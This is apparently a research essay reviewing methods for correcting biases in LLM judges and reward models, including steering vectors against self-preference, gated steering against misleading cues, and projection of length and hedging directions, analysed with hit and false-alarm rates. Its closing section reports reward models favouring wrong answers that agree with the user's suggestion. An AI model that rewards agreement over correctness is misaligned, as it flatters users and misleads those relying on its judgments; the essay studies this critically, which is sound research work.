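H = 0.80 × 0.13 + 0.20 × m = 0.104 + 0.2m

If steering flipped the misses as often as the correct votes for GPT-3.5, m is 0.23 and H is 0.15. Then d′ falls to 0.09, and c rises to about +1.1. In that case, Llama can hardly tell the summaries apart, and its bias against its own summaries is more than twice as strong as its earlier bias towards them. Even if steering corrected every miss (m = 1), d′ would be only 0.61.

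In 100 pairs where Llama's summary is better and 100 where it is worse, steering would correct at most 69 wrong verdicts and make about 81 correct ones wrong. A test limited to the unjustified votes would show 48 or 49 corrections and no new errors.

The result depends on the assumed starting rates:

| H before | FA before | d′ before | d′ after, m = 0.23 | d′ after, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
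| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1.07 |

The second row fits the average probability of 0.52 that Llama gave its own summaries when authorship was hidden. The third fits an earlier experiment in *Manipulating Self-Preference in LLMs* (Nguyen, Barzdukas and colleagues, 2025), where Llama picked its own summary 77.5% of the time. In the first three rows, sensitivity falls for any value of m. In the last row, Llama could barely discriminate to begin with, and sensitivity would rise if m were above about 0.28. But a value near 1 is unlikely, because the vector would have to correct almost every miss while overturning 87% of the hits.

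Under the first set of assumptions, fine-tuning raises d′ to about 1.1 if it flipped few of the misses, and higher if it flipped many. It also brings c close to 0. The labels seem to have improved discrimination as well as moved the threshold, as with the training on correct answers in Dong and colleagues' experiments.

The optimised vector with authorship hidden did less damage to the justified votes than the contrastive one, but it overturned about half of the correct votes in both groups, as replacing them with coin tosses would have done. If m were 0.50, d′ would be 0.69, and it would match the original 0.84 only if m were about 0.80.

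Barzdukas and colleagues also point out that this vector brought Llama's average probability for its own summary to 0.50, near the reference average of 0.48. That is weak evidence of better judging, because a judge that gave every summary a probability of 0.50 would have the same average.

### Flips in both directions

If steering only moved the threshold, it would turn some of Llama's votes for its own summary into votes for GPT-3.5's, but no vote could change the other way. Flips in both directions therefore mean steering has changed how the judge ranks the pairs. This test requires no assumption about the starting rates or about m.

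The contrastive vector fails the test because it turned 23% of the correct votes for GPT-3.5 into votes for Llama. Its other flips look much like a threshold shift. With the starting rates of 0.80 and 0.50, a threshold strict enough to overturn 97% of the unjustified votes would also overturn about 88% of the justified ones, close to the reported 87%. So the vector seems to have made Llama much stricter with its own summaries and also made some of its other verdicts wrong.

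Chance could also cause flips in both directions, although Llama had given these verdicts consistently in both orders before steering. The paper doesn't report a repeat of the unsteered run, which would show how many verdicts change without steering.

The other is the order of the summaries. With authorship hidden, Llama answers "1" or "2". A vector that favours "1" by a constant amount helps Llama's summary when it comes first and hurts it when it comes second. This is a pure threshold shift between positions, but it looks like flips in both directions when we count votes for Llama and GPT-3.5. Separate flip rates for the two orders would reveal the shift.

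Barzdukas and colleagues name order bias as a likely confound and recommend scoring summaries one at a time. They also suggest that unjustified self-preference may lie along one direction in the activations, while justified self-preference and correct votes for the other summary involve different directions or a nonlinear pattern. But a single direction that means "pick the other summary" could explain the loss of justified votes, since it would overturn both kinds of self-preference. The 23% is harder to explain with one direction, unless order bias is responsible.

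In the earlier experiment, the vector that best reduced self-preference was much better at increasing it. In one direction, it turned about 85% of Llama's votes for GPT-3.5 into votes for Llama, but in the other it overturned only about 26% of Llama's votes for itself. A threshold shift could produce this asymmetry, because a judge that favors itself tends to pick its own summary by a wide margin and the other model's by a narrow one.

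### The strange result for the warning

The warning told Llama that evaluators tend to favour their own outputs, but that it should still pick its own summary if that summary was objectively better. According to the table, the warning corrected none of the unjustified votes and reversed all of the justified ones, along with 88% of the correct votes for GPT-3.5. Llama would then have been wrong about nearly every pair in the three groups. A judge can't be wrong that consistently without information about which summary is better, so a warning is unlikely to have had this effect.

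The last two figures may be the shares of votes that Llama kept, since the paper also defines stability as the share of correct votes preserved. The warning would then have changed 0%, 0% and 12% of the votes, which is much more plausible. The whole table can't report shares kept, because fine-tuning on the reference verdicts would then have overturned about 90% of the correct votes. The figures for the optimised vector with labels shown follow a similarly odd pattern, so they are also doubtful. On either reading, the warning did nothing to reduce unjustified self-preference.

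### Errors in the reference verdicts

Human evaluators checked 283 of the reference verdicts and agreed with 80.2% of them. They agreed with 84.7% where Llama's vote for itself counted as justified and with 90.5% where Llama had correctly voted for GPT-3.5. But where Llama's vote for itself counted as unjustified, they agreed with only 43.8% and sided with Llama in more than half of the pairs.

This makes the 97% figure hard to interpret. If the humans were right and steering flipped these votes regardless of which summary was better, then out of every 100 supposedly unjustified votes, it would have corrected about 42 wrong votes and turned about 55 correct votes into errors.

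The agreement rate is this low partly because the group contains only pairs where Llama and the reference disagree, and the reference is wrong more often on those pairs than overall. For example, if the reference is right 90% of the time, Llama is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 26% of all pairs. Llama is wrong on 18% of all pairs in that group and the reference on 8%, so the reference is wrong in 31% of the disagreements, compared with 10% overall.

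The group was probably also small. The overall agreement rate is a weighted average of the three group rates, so if all 283 verdicts belong to these groups, between 31 and 62 of them concern unjustified votes.

Reference verdicts of this kind are more reliable for averages than for individual pairs. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and compared a panel of three models with human annotators on 100 pairs of answers. The panel preferred the stronger model's answer in 66% of pairs and the humans did in 63%, but the two agreed on only 74 pairs. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in a win rate, but each one still puts a pair in the wrong group when researchers sort votes into justified and unjustified.

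*Breaking the Mirror* also doesn't mention separate pairs for training and testing. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on "all examples" of the three groups, so the fine-tuned model's result may partly reflect memorised verdicts. They trained the optimised vector on only a fifth of the unjustified votes, so memorisation is a less likely explanation for its 97%, but testing it on new articles would still be fairer.

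### Separating self-preference from quality

Chen, Wang and colleagues measure self-preference as the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the reference win rate. In terms of hits and false alarms, this is

bias = (share of pairs where its own answer is worse × FA) − (share where its own answer is better × (1 − H))

The bias is zero when undeserved wins and undeserved losses are equally common. A judge that chose at random would also score zero if the two models were equally good, so the measure captures a judge's leaning but not its ability to discriminate. For one pairing, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a bias of 0.2 percentage points, compared with 25.6 for the version without instruction training.

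A high false-alarm rate doesn't prove self-preference either. A judge with a d′ of 0 and no leaning picks its own worse answer half the time, simply because it can't tell which is worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a group that includes five of the six researchers behind *Breaking the Mirror*, added a control for this. They took questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and asked the judge again:

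self-preference = P(votes for its own worse answer) − P(votes for another model's worse answer)

On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. In comparisons of answers to general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own worse answers a probability of 39.1%, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' worse answers. On reading-comprehension questions, it gave its own worse answers 7.6 points less than other models' worse ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tested on the same kind of news summaries as in the steering experiment, also favoured their own worse summaries about 20 points less than other models' worse ones.

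The two worse answers may not be equally bad, but the results changed little when Roytburg and colleagues matched them more strictly. They warn that existing fixes may be correcting a judge's uncertainty about hard questions rather than a preference for itself. The warning may apply to their own earlier vectors, because the steering experiment had no control with a third model's summaries, and Llama might have voted just as often for another model's worse summary.

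Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, use different answer pairs to measure a judge's leaning toward its own answers and its discrimination. For leaning, they use pairs whose answers are nearly equal in quality according to two reference models. They count how often the judge picks its own answer in both presentation orders and subtract how often it picks a given third-party answer in both orders. For discrimination, they use pairs where one answer is clearly better.

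| Judge | Leaning towards itself (points) | Correct on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | +30.7 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | +2.4 | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −6.0 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −22.9 | 84% |

The judges are almost equally good at recognising clearly better answers, but they differ greatly in how much they favour their own. Some, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, are biased against their own answers, so pushing every judge away from its own answers would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 more biased.

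Llama's result also supports the suspicion about order bias. When Llama compared two third-party answers of equal quality, it picked a given answer in both orders only 8% of the time, so their order decided roughly 84% of these comparisons.

### Recognising an answer and being told whose it is

A judge may favour its own answer because it recognises the style or because a label identifies the author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated one another's sets from 1 to 7. Without labels, self-preference in the average rating disappeared after the researchers adjusted for set quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same ratings.

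The researchers then matched sets that a judge had rated about equally and labelled each as either the judge's own selection or another language model's. Sets labelled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher, regardless of their actual source. The label works like the fabricated citation in the cue-bonus example, and hiding the label removes the bonus.

Hiding authorship doesn't help when the preference comes from the content. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. This included a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of the rankings. Showing the models' names reduced this self-preference by about 8%. Perhaps telling a judge directly that an answer is its own has more effect than showing it the model's name.

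### Whether other fixes keep the deserved wins

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to make it harder for judges to recognise their own answers. Each judge compared two answers, one correct and one wrong, to multiple-choice questions about long texts. Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms made it pick its own wrong answers less often. Accuracy on these pairs rose by 3 to 7 percentage points for four of the judges. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers.

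Unlike most researchers in this area, Mahbub and Feng also applied the synonym fix to pairs where the judge's own answer was correct. Overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three, with changes ranging from +5.35% for Llama-3.1-8B to −2.80% for DeepSeek-V3. They conclude that using synonyms preserves justified self-preference much better than steering does, and the losses are far smaller than in the steering experiment.

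But steering didn't improve discrimination in every judge. Mistral-Small-24B picked its own wrong answers 6.7 points less often, yet its overall accuracy fell slightly. So it must also have stopped picking at least as many of its own correct answers, which a threshold shift could cause. The other judges' gains could also come from a better-placed threshold. To tell, we would need to know how often each judge picks its own answers when they are right and, separately, when they are wrong.

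Yang and colleagues have the judge choose the better answer on five separate criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, and take the majority. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in four strongly biased judges, and by 69.9% in LongCat-Flash-Chat. They say discrimination on clear pairs stayed comparable, but give no figures. Those pairs also weren't chosen to include the judge's own answers, so they can't show whether the judge still picks its own answer when it is better.

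Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style. This reduced the bias from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. But their measure would also fall if the judge rejected more of its own good answers.

Removing differences in style can make self-preference worse. When Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer into its own style, it picked its own wrong answers more often. With no difference in style left, it chose the answer that matched its own conclusion. If that conclusion is wrong, the judge's evidence favours the wrong answer, and a different threshold would correct that vote only by also reversing some votes for its own correct answers.

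## Steering a judge against misleading cues

Researchers can show a judge the same answer with and without a misleading cue, because they can attach a note to the answer and change nothing else. They can't isolate the judge's own style this way when they study self-preference. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used such pairs in *Inside the Unfair Judge* to find a direction in a judge's activations for each cue, then steered the judge along and against it. Here the positive verdict is acceptance, a score above the user's threshold, so a positive c means the judge is reluctant to accept.

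### Seven cues

Xu and colleagues took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and social stereotypes, and had one of six models answer each question. For each of seven cues, they made a favourable and an unfavourable version of every answer, for a total of 63,000 versions. Four of the cues add notes or labels around the answer without changing it. For the other three, a language model inserted citations or reworded the text. Seven judges then scored the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the average change in scores from Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the original answers 5.84 on average.

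| Cue | Unfavourable version | Change | Favourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | Most reviewers disliked it | −1.56 | Most reviewers liked it | −0.46 |
| Diversity | Written by an extremist | −0.94 | Written by an LGBTQ+ advocate | −0.19 |
| Authority | "Citation needed" marks | −0.79 | Invented citation | +0.02 |
| Verbosity | Shortened | −0.60 | Padded | +0.16 |
| Refinement | Unreviewed AI output | −0.57 | Carefully revised | +0.77 |
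| Prestige | Labelled GPT-2 | −0.38 | Labelled GPT-4 | +0.01 |
| Sentiment | Emotional tone | −0.07 | Scholarly tone | +0.17 |

The unfavourable cues lowered the average score each of the seven judges gave, by 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Most of the favourable cues had little effect, and a note that reviewers had liked the answer lowered its score. All seven judges date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may react differently.

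The researchers attached the same kinds of notes to good and bad answers, so a bad review here was no reason to doubt an answer. For four of the cues, they also asked people to compare the versions with and without the note. The average ratings were between 2.96 and 2.99 on a scale where 3 means equal quality. The people had an easier task than the judge, though, because they saw both versions and could tell that the answer itself was the same.

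### Finding the direction and the strength

The steering experiments all use Llama-3.1-8B, with a prompt that asks for a single number and no reasoning. For each answer, with and without the unfavourable cue, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token before the score, in every layer. They kept only the pairs where the cue had cut the score by at least 2 points, and subtracted the activation without the cue from the activation with it. One of their steering directions is a kind of median of these differences, and another is the axis along which the differences vary most. A third comes from a linear classifier that separates activations without the cue from those that the cue had moved furthest.

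The researchers kept only pairs where the score fell, so their direction reflects the difference between high and low scores as well as the presence of the cue. *VERA* (2026) describes a similar problem. A direction computed by comparing a judge's correct and incorrect verdicts can partly reflect which verdict the judge was about to give, so VERA compares only judgments with the same verdict. The equivalent here would be to compare versions that received the same score, although the resulting direction might not affect scores at all.

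Steering adds αv to the activation h in one layer, where v is the direction. A positive strength α pushes the judge towards the biased state and a negative α pushes it away. Xu and colleagues used development data to choose the layer where activations with and without the cue were easiest to tell apart, usually in the second half of the model. They then looked for the α with the largest effect, requiring that at least 93% of the outputs be valid scores and that the rank correlation with the judge's original scores be at least as high as after a comparable change to the text.

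### Reproducing the bias on clean answers

The forward test added the direction to answers that had no cue. The table compares the resulting shift in scores with the effect of the cue itself. Both are measured by the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

| Unfavourable cue | Cue in the text | Its own direction | Other cues' directions | Random directions |
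|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bandwagon | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Diversity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Refinement | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Steering moved the scores about twice as far as the cue did, because the researchers looked for the largest permitted effect rather than one that matched the cue's. It also moved them 6 to 11 times as far as steering in random directions at the same strength, but random directions are a weak control, as they were in Dong and colleagues' experiments.

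The test with other cues' directions is more informative. They moved scores less than half as far as the cue's own direction, so part of the effect is specific to the cue. But they still moved scores 72% to 91% as far as the cue in the text did. A direction from bad reviews, say, therefore has a large component that lowers the score of an answer whatever is supposedly wrong with it. (For authority, the comparison is less exact, because the two figures come from different kinds of direction.)

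Xu and colleagues read this as evidence of a subspace that all the biases share. The result could also reflect a general direction for low scores. A direction computed from high-scoring and low-scoring answers without any cues would help decide between the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

### What a restored score shows

In the reverse test, the researchers subtracted the direction from answers with an unfavourable cue. They measured the fraction by which this narrowed the gap between the scores with and without the cue. For comparison, they had a language model rewrite the answers in neutral terms.

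| Unfavourable cue | Gap closed by steering | On held-out answers | With rank correlation of at least 0.85 | Gap closed by rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 62% | 54% | 42% | 11% |
| Bandwagon | 61% | 51% | 38% | 9% |
| Refinement | 52% | 45% | 45% | 15% |

Xu and colleagues present steering as a way to test what causes the bias, not as a debiasing method. The results are convincing for that purpose because steering one way along a single direction lowers scores, steering the opposite way raises them, and the direction still works on answers that were not used to find it.

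It's much less clear that the judge became fairer. The reverse test used only answers whose scores the cue had lowered by at least 2 points. These scores were all too low by the researchers' standard, so anything that raised scores would have seemed to correct them.

Suppose that the cue cut these scores by 3 points and that the vector adds 2 points to any answer. The vector would then close 67% of the gap, slightly more than it did in the experiment. Suppose also that, without a cue, good answers average 6.5 and bad ones 5, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the user accepts everything above 6. Steering the judge on these answers would raise the acceptance rate from 69% to 99% for good answers and from 16% to 84% for bad ones. The judge's d′ would stay at 1.5, but c would fall from +0.25 to −1.75.

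The paper reports no reverse steering of clean answers, or of answers that deserved a low score. In its forward test, adding the vector lowered the scores of answers that had no cue, so subtracting it would probably raise them. The paper reports controls with random directions and other cues' directions only for the forward test, but they would also have been useful for reverse steering. If subtracting the bandwagon direction restored scores that a missing citation had lowered, much of the repair would come from the judge scoring more leniently.

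The condition on rank correlation doesn't rule out leniency either. Adding 2 points to every answer's score leaves the order unchanged, so it fully satisfies the condition unless scores pile up at the top of the scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) notes that rank statistics can't detect a judge's severity in essay scoring. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, its judges ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 below.

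The condition does limit how much steering can change the judge's discrimination, for better or worse. If the judge originally ranked a bad answer above a good one, correcting the order would lower the rank correlation. But the limit is loose. For bandwagon, the best reverse shift had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the original scores. If the scores were continuous and normally distributed, about 26% of all pairs of answers would be in a different order. Steering could have made discrimination noticeably worse and still met the condition.

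The gap between distributions can also be small even when individual scores are wrong. If two answers originally scored 8 and 5, and steering gives them 5 and 8, the gap is zero although both scores are wrong.

The researchers also didn't test how well the judge's scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones, although the benchmarks come with reference answers. They could have computed the AUC before the cue, with it, and after steering. The paper defines the judge's input as the question and the answer, but the prompts in the appendix have a slot only for the answer. If the judge received only the answer, it couldn't check whether the answer fitted the question, so its original scores would be a poor standard of fairness.

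Even with a sensible prompt, the judge's original verdict is sometimes wrong and the cue happens to correct it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) counted both harmful and helpful changes of verdict in agentic judges that can check evidence themselves. A set of instructions distilled from the judge's past runs reduced harmful changes from 18% to 8%, but also reduced helpful ones from 30% to 13%. Both reductions would count as success if the only measure were how often the judge returned to its original verdict.

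### Steering only when a detector finds the cue

A blanket shift raises clean and affected answers together. Gated steering first uses a detector to decide whether an answer needs correction:

h′ = h + g(x) · αv

Here g(x) is 1 if the detector finds the cue in input x and 0 if it doesn't, and α is negative if v points towards the bias. A blanket shift is the special case where g is always 1. A gate corrects only the answers with the cue. Unlike a constant shift, it can therefore align the judge's criterion for those answers with its criterion for the rest, which can raise the pooled AUC.

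*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced gating because applying a vector for refusing harmful requests to every prompt made models refuse everything. The gate applies the vector only when the activation's similarity to a second vector, which represents the condition, passes a threshold.

*FairSteer* (2025) applies the idea to social bias in question answering. A linear classifier estimates whether the model's activation shows bias. If the classifier detects bias, the method adjusts the activation by adding a vector computed from a small set of biased and unbiased prompts.

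The researchers acknowledge two weaknesses that would also matter for a judge. A linear classifier may miss non-linear forms of bias, and the prompts used to build the vector may not represent every type of bias that occurs in practice. A detector trained on a benchmark's questions may also learn which kind of answer tends to be right on that benchmark. It would then add information to the model's own judgment, as CaLLM's decision trees may.

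Xu and colleagues suggest gating as a possible extension but did not test it, though they built a detector that could serve as the gate. It measures how far the activation lies along the bias directions in each layer and predicts whether the cue will lower the judge's score by at least 1 point. On three benchmarks it had not trained on, its AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.62 for GPT-4o-mini, which read only the answer's text and had no training for the task. A more complex version of the detector did better on the benchmarks it had trained on, with an AUC of 0.90, but reached only 0.75 on the new ones.

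The new benchmarks contained the same seven cues, so these figures don't show whether the detector would recognise an eighth. Similar detectors may work for order effects. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that in four judges, activations before the verdict predict whether swapping two answers will change the judge's choice, and that the prediction carries over to a second benchmark.

Detecting a cue is easier than detecting whether it harmed the score. Using the same kind of activation features, Xu and colleagues distinguished answers with an unfavourable cue from answers without one at an AUC of 0.97. But many cues leave the score unchanged, so a gate that opened for every cue would raise scores that needed no correction.

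### What detector errors cost

A variant of the earlier cue-bonus example shows how good a detector has to be. The cue lowers the evidence by 2 and appears in half of the answers, regardless of quality. The gate adds 2 whenever the detector reports the cue. Suppose the detector's evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, one for answers with the cue and one for answers without it. Suppose also that its threshold is where the curves cross and that its errors are unrelated to answer quality. With an AUC of 0.82, the detector finds 74% of the cues and falsely reports a cue in 26% of the answers without one. With an AUC of 0.97, the rates are 91% and 9%.

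| Fix | Within-cue AUC | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Blanket shift | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Gate, detector AUC 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Graded gate, detector AUC 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Gate, detector AUC 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gate, perfect detector | 0.86 | 0.86 |

With the weaker detector, gating barely helps overall and makes the judge worse at ranking answers of the same kind, because it corrects some answers with the cue but not others, which adds noise. Individual errors are harmful too. A judge that accepts every answer scored above 0.75 accepts a bad answer without the cue 23% of the time, but 89% of the time if the gate mistakenly applies the correction to it.

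The graded gate in the table follows *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025), which multiplies the steering strength by the detector's probability instead of switching steering on or off. An uncertain detection then causes a small error instead of a large one. The method was developed to make models less toxic, and it did so with less damage to other abilities than steering at a fixed strength.

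Gating can do more harm than good when the cue is rare. If 10% of the answers have the cue, the pooled AUC is 0.82 without correction, because the bias affects few comparisons. A simple gate with the weaker detector lowers the AUC to 0.78, because about three quarters of the answers it corrects don't have the cue. A higher gate threshold would reduce this harm but miss more cues.

The example assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to answer quality, which may be wrong if its directions partly represent low scores. The detector would then tend to mistake bad answers for unfairly treated ones and raise their scores, directly reducing discrimination. Xu and colleagues saw no link between an answer's score and its position in a two-dimensional map of the activations. This is somewhat reassuring, but such a map leaves out most of the detail.

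Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train their detector to distinguish inputs that need steering from a control set that should not be steered. For a judge, the control set should include many bad answers without a misleading cue, so that the detector can't succeed by detecting low scores.

Even with a perfect detector, one would still have to choose how strong to make the correction. The note about bad reviews lowered an answer's score by 2.46 points on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, but by only 1.03 on the medical questions of PubMedQA. A vector that added back the average of 1.56 points would leave scores 0.9 points too low on CommonsenseQA and about half a point too high on PubMedQA.

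## Removing a length signal from reward models

Unlike a steering vector of fixed strength, projection removes however much of the cue's direction each answer's activation contains. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested projection on reward models, whose biases can spread to the models trained with their scores.

They tested five reward models. Three are from Skywork's second series, one built on Llama (8 billion parameters) and two on Qwen (8 billion and 0.6 billion). The fourth, from the research institute AllenAI, is also built on Llama. The fifth, from the OpenAssistant project, dates from 2023 and is built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model. Of two answers, a reward model picks the one it scores higher. Picking the longer answer counts as the positive verdict here, so a positive c means the judge is biased toward the shorter one.

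### A penalty for long answers

The length test uses GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because a solution can get longer without becoming more or less correct. Llama-3.1-8B solved each problem 100 times, and the researchers drew one correct and one incorrect solution from these attempts. The same model then padded the correct solution to make a verbose version. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose correct ones 477. Each reward model compared each correct version with the incorrect solution. A reward model unaffected by length should do equally well in both comparisons.

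| Reward model | Picks the concise correct answer | Picks the verbose correct answer | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when the two are about equally long. Its 84% comes from length alone, yet a test in which every correct answer was verbose would have ranked it first. The four newer models penalise padding, as the LLM judges from 2026 do. Some of the penalty may be deserved, because the small model that wrote the padding could have added mistakes or confusing steps.

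No pair contains a long wrong answer, so the test gives a hit rate but no false-alarm rate, and we can't calculate d′ or c without both.

Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to training. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) note in *Patterning in Practice* that people chose the longer answer 56% to 63% of the time in open collections of human preferences. Reward models trained on such data turn this mild imbalance into a strong preference. Skywork's developers therefore curated their training data, keeping 26 million of 40 million pairs. If this curation caused the penalty, the penalty is an overcorrection that was in the weights before anyone applied a fix at inference time. The study didn't compare these models with uncurated versions, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

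The penalty also doesn't extend to all long answers. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, presents each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as bold text and lists. The better answer has the more elaborate style in its Easy pairs, and the worse answer does in its Hard pairs. AllenAI-Llama-8B had the largest penalty for padded maths solutions, but it strongly favours elaborate answers on RM-Bench. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it got 90.7% of the Easy pairs right and only 43.8% of the Hard ones. When it scored 64 unpadded solutions to each maths problem, the correlation between score and length was only 0.03. A correction fitted to padded maths solutions may therefore be wrong for other answers.

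### Why projection can change a verdict

The last layer of a typical reward model computes the score r from the activation h at the answer's last token, using a list of weights w:

r = w · h

Adding a steering vector v at this point shifts every score by the same amount, w · v, just as it shifted every yes-or-no margin equally. It therefore can't change which of two answers scores higher.

To find a direction for projection, Fein and colleagues took the average activation for verbose correct solutions, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to a length of 1. With p for this direction, projection removes the component of h along it:

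h′ = h − (p · h)p

r′ = w · h − (w · p)(p · h)

The factor w · p is the same for every answer and measures how strongly the model rewards movement along p. The factor p · h differs between answers, so projection changes their scores by different amounts. For example, if w · p is 0.5, projection lowers the score of a concise correct answer with a p · h of 1 from 2.0 to 1.5, and the score of a verbose wrong answer with a p · h of 3 from 2.6 to 1.1. The correct answer then has the higher score.

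In a model that penalises length, w · p is negative, so projection gives points back to long answers. The same formula works against either bias, so the researcher doesn't need to know which one the model has. Projection is equivalent to replacing the weights w with w − (w · p)p, so it changes the weights the judge applies to the same evidence rather than just moving its threshold.

But p · h measures whatever distinguished the padded solutions from the originals, not length itself, so two answers of equal length can have different values. Projection can therefore also reorder answers of the same length, which may improve or worsen the ranking.

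Adding a constant vector in earlier layers can still reorder answers. Sun and colleagues computed the average difference between formatted and plain answers and subtracted it in those layers. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on Normal pairs fell from 75.8% to 60.9%, and five other reward models ended between 46% and 54%, about as good as guessing.

### Smaller gaps, but no better judgment at equal length

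The table shows the maths results after projection. It also gives accuracy on RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the best of four answers to questions about safety, reasoning and other subjects.

| Reward model | Concise, after | Verbose, after | Gap before | Gap after | RewardBench 2 before | RewardBench 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 45.8% | 46.6% | +34.2 | +0.8 | 26.4% | 24.2% |
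| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.3% | 69.8% | −7.5 | −5.5 | 89.4% | 89.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.5% | 81.4% | −13.9 | −3.1 | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 78.9% | 75.9% | −11.8 | −3.0 | 69.8% | 69.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.9% | 75.5% | −25.0 | −6.4 | 79.8% | 77.9% |

The gap shrank in all five models, although the change in Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. Accuracy with concise answers is the closest measure here to a within-cue AUC, since the right and wrong solutions are about equally long. In the newer models, this accuracy changed by less than a point. They became fairer to long answers but no better at telling right solutions from wrong ones at a given length.

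Fairer treatment alone should still raise pooled discrimination. If padding shifts the difference between two scores by a fixed amount and these differences follow a normal distribution, AllenAI-Llama-8B's fall from 81.2% to 56.2% corresponds to a penalty of 0.73 standard deviations. With the same penalty on padded wrong answers, the model would score a concise correct answer above a padded wrong one 95% of the time. After projection, this would fall to 87%, while accuracy with the padding on the correct answer rises from 56% to 76%. The average of the two would rise from 75% to 81%. DeBERTa wouldn't gain anything, because without its length bias its scores would no longer separate correct answers from wrong ones.

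On RewardBench 2, average accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues describe this as no worse than before, within a margin of 5 points, but that margin is wide, about the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard. The projection's effect on the correlation between score and length also differed between models. DeBERTa's correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.07, as intended, but AllenAI-Llama-8B's rose from 0.37 to 0.44, because it had been classified from the maths problems as a model that penalises length.

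The researchers also tested a common use of reward models, picking the best of many answers. A small Llama model wrote 64 solutions to each maths problem, and each reward model chose one. Projection raised the average share of correct choices from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model changed by more than 0.4 points.

### Hedged answers

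Reward models also penalise expressions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. They computed a second direction from hedged and direct versions of the same answers. After they projected it out, the average penalty was close to zero, and no model had a penalty above 2 points.

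A good judge should prefer the direct version of an answer it can recognise as correct and be more open to the hedged version of one it can't. Preferring the direct version therefore counts as a hit on questions where the model ranks the correct answer above the wrong one, and as a false alarm on questions where it doesn't. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B originally had a hit rate of 99.7% and a false-alarm rate of 98.6%, so it preferred the direct version almost regardless of whether it ranked the correct answer higher. Projection changed the rates to 65.4% and 33.7%.

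That moves c from −2.5 to about 0 and raises d′ from 0.55 to 0.82. But d′ is unreliable when rates are this close to 100%, and it rose in three of the five models and fell in two. In all five, c ended within about 0.25 of zero. Projection mainly removed an extreme leaning, so the model's existing knowledge could affect more of its verdicts.

### Sycophancy and model style

Projection did not work for sycophancy, defined here as a preference for answers that agree with the user. The researchers added a suggested answer to each question. On questions the reward models could otherwise get right, they favored a wrong suggestion 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of the time.

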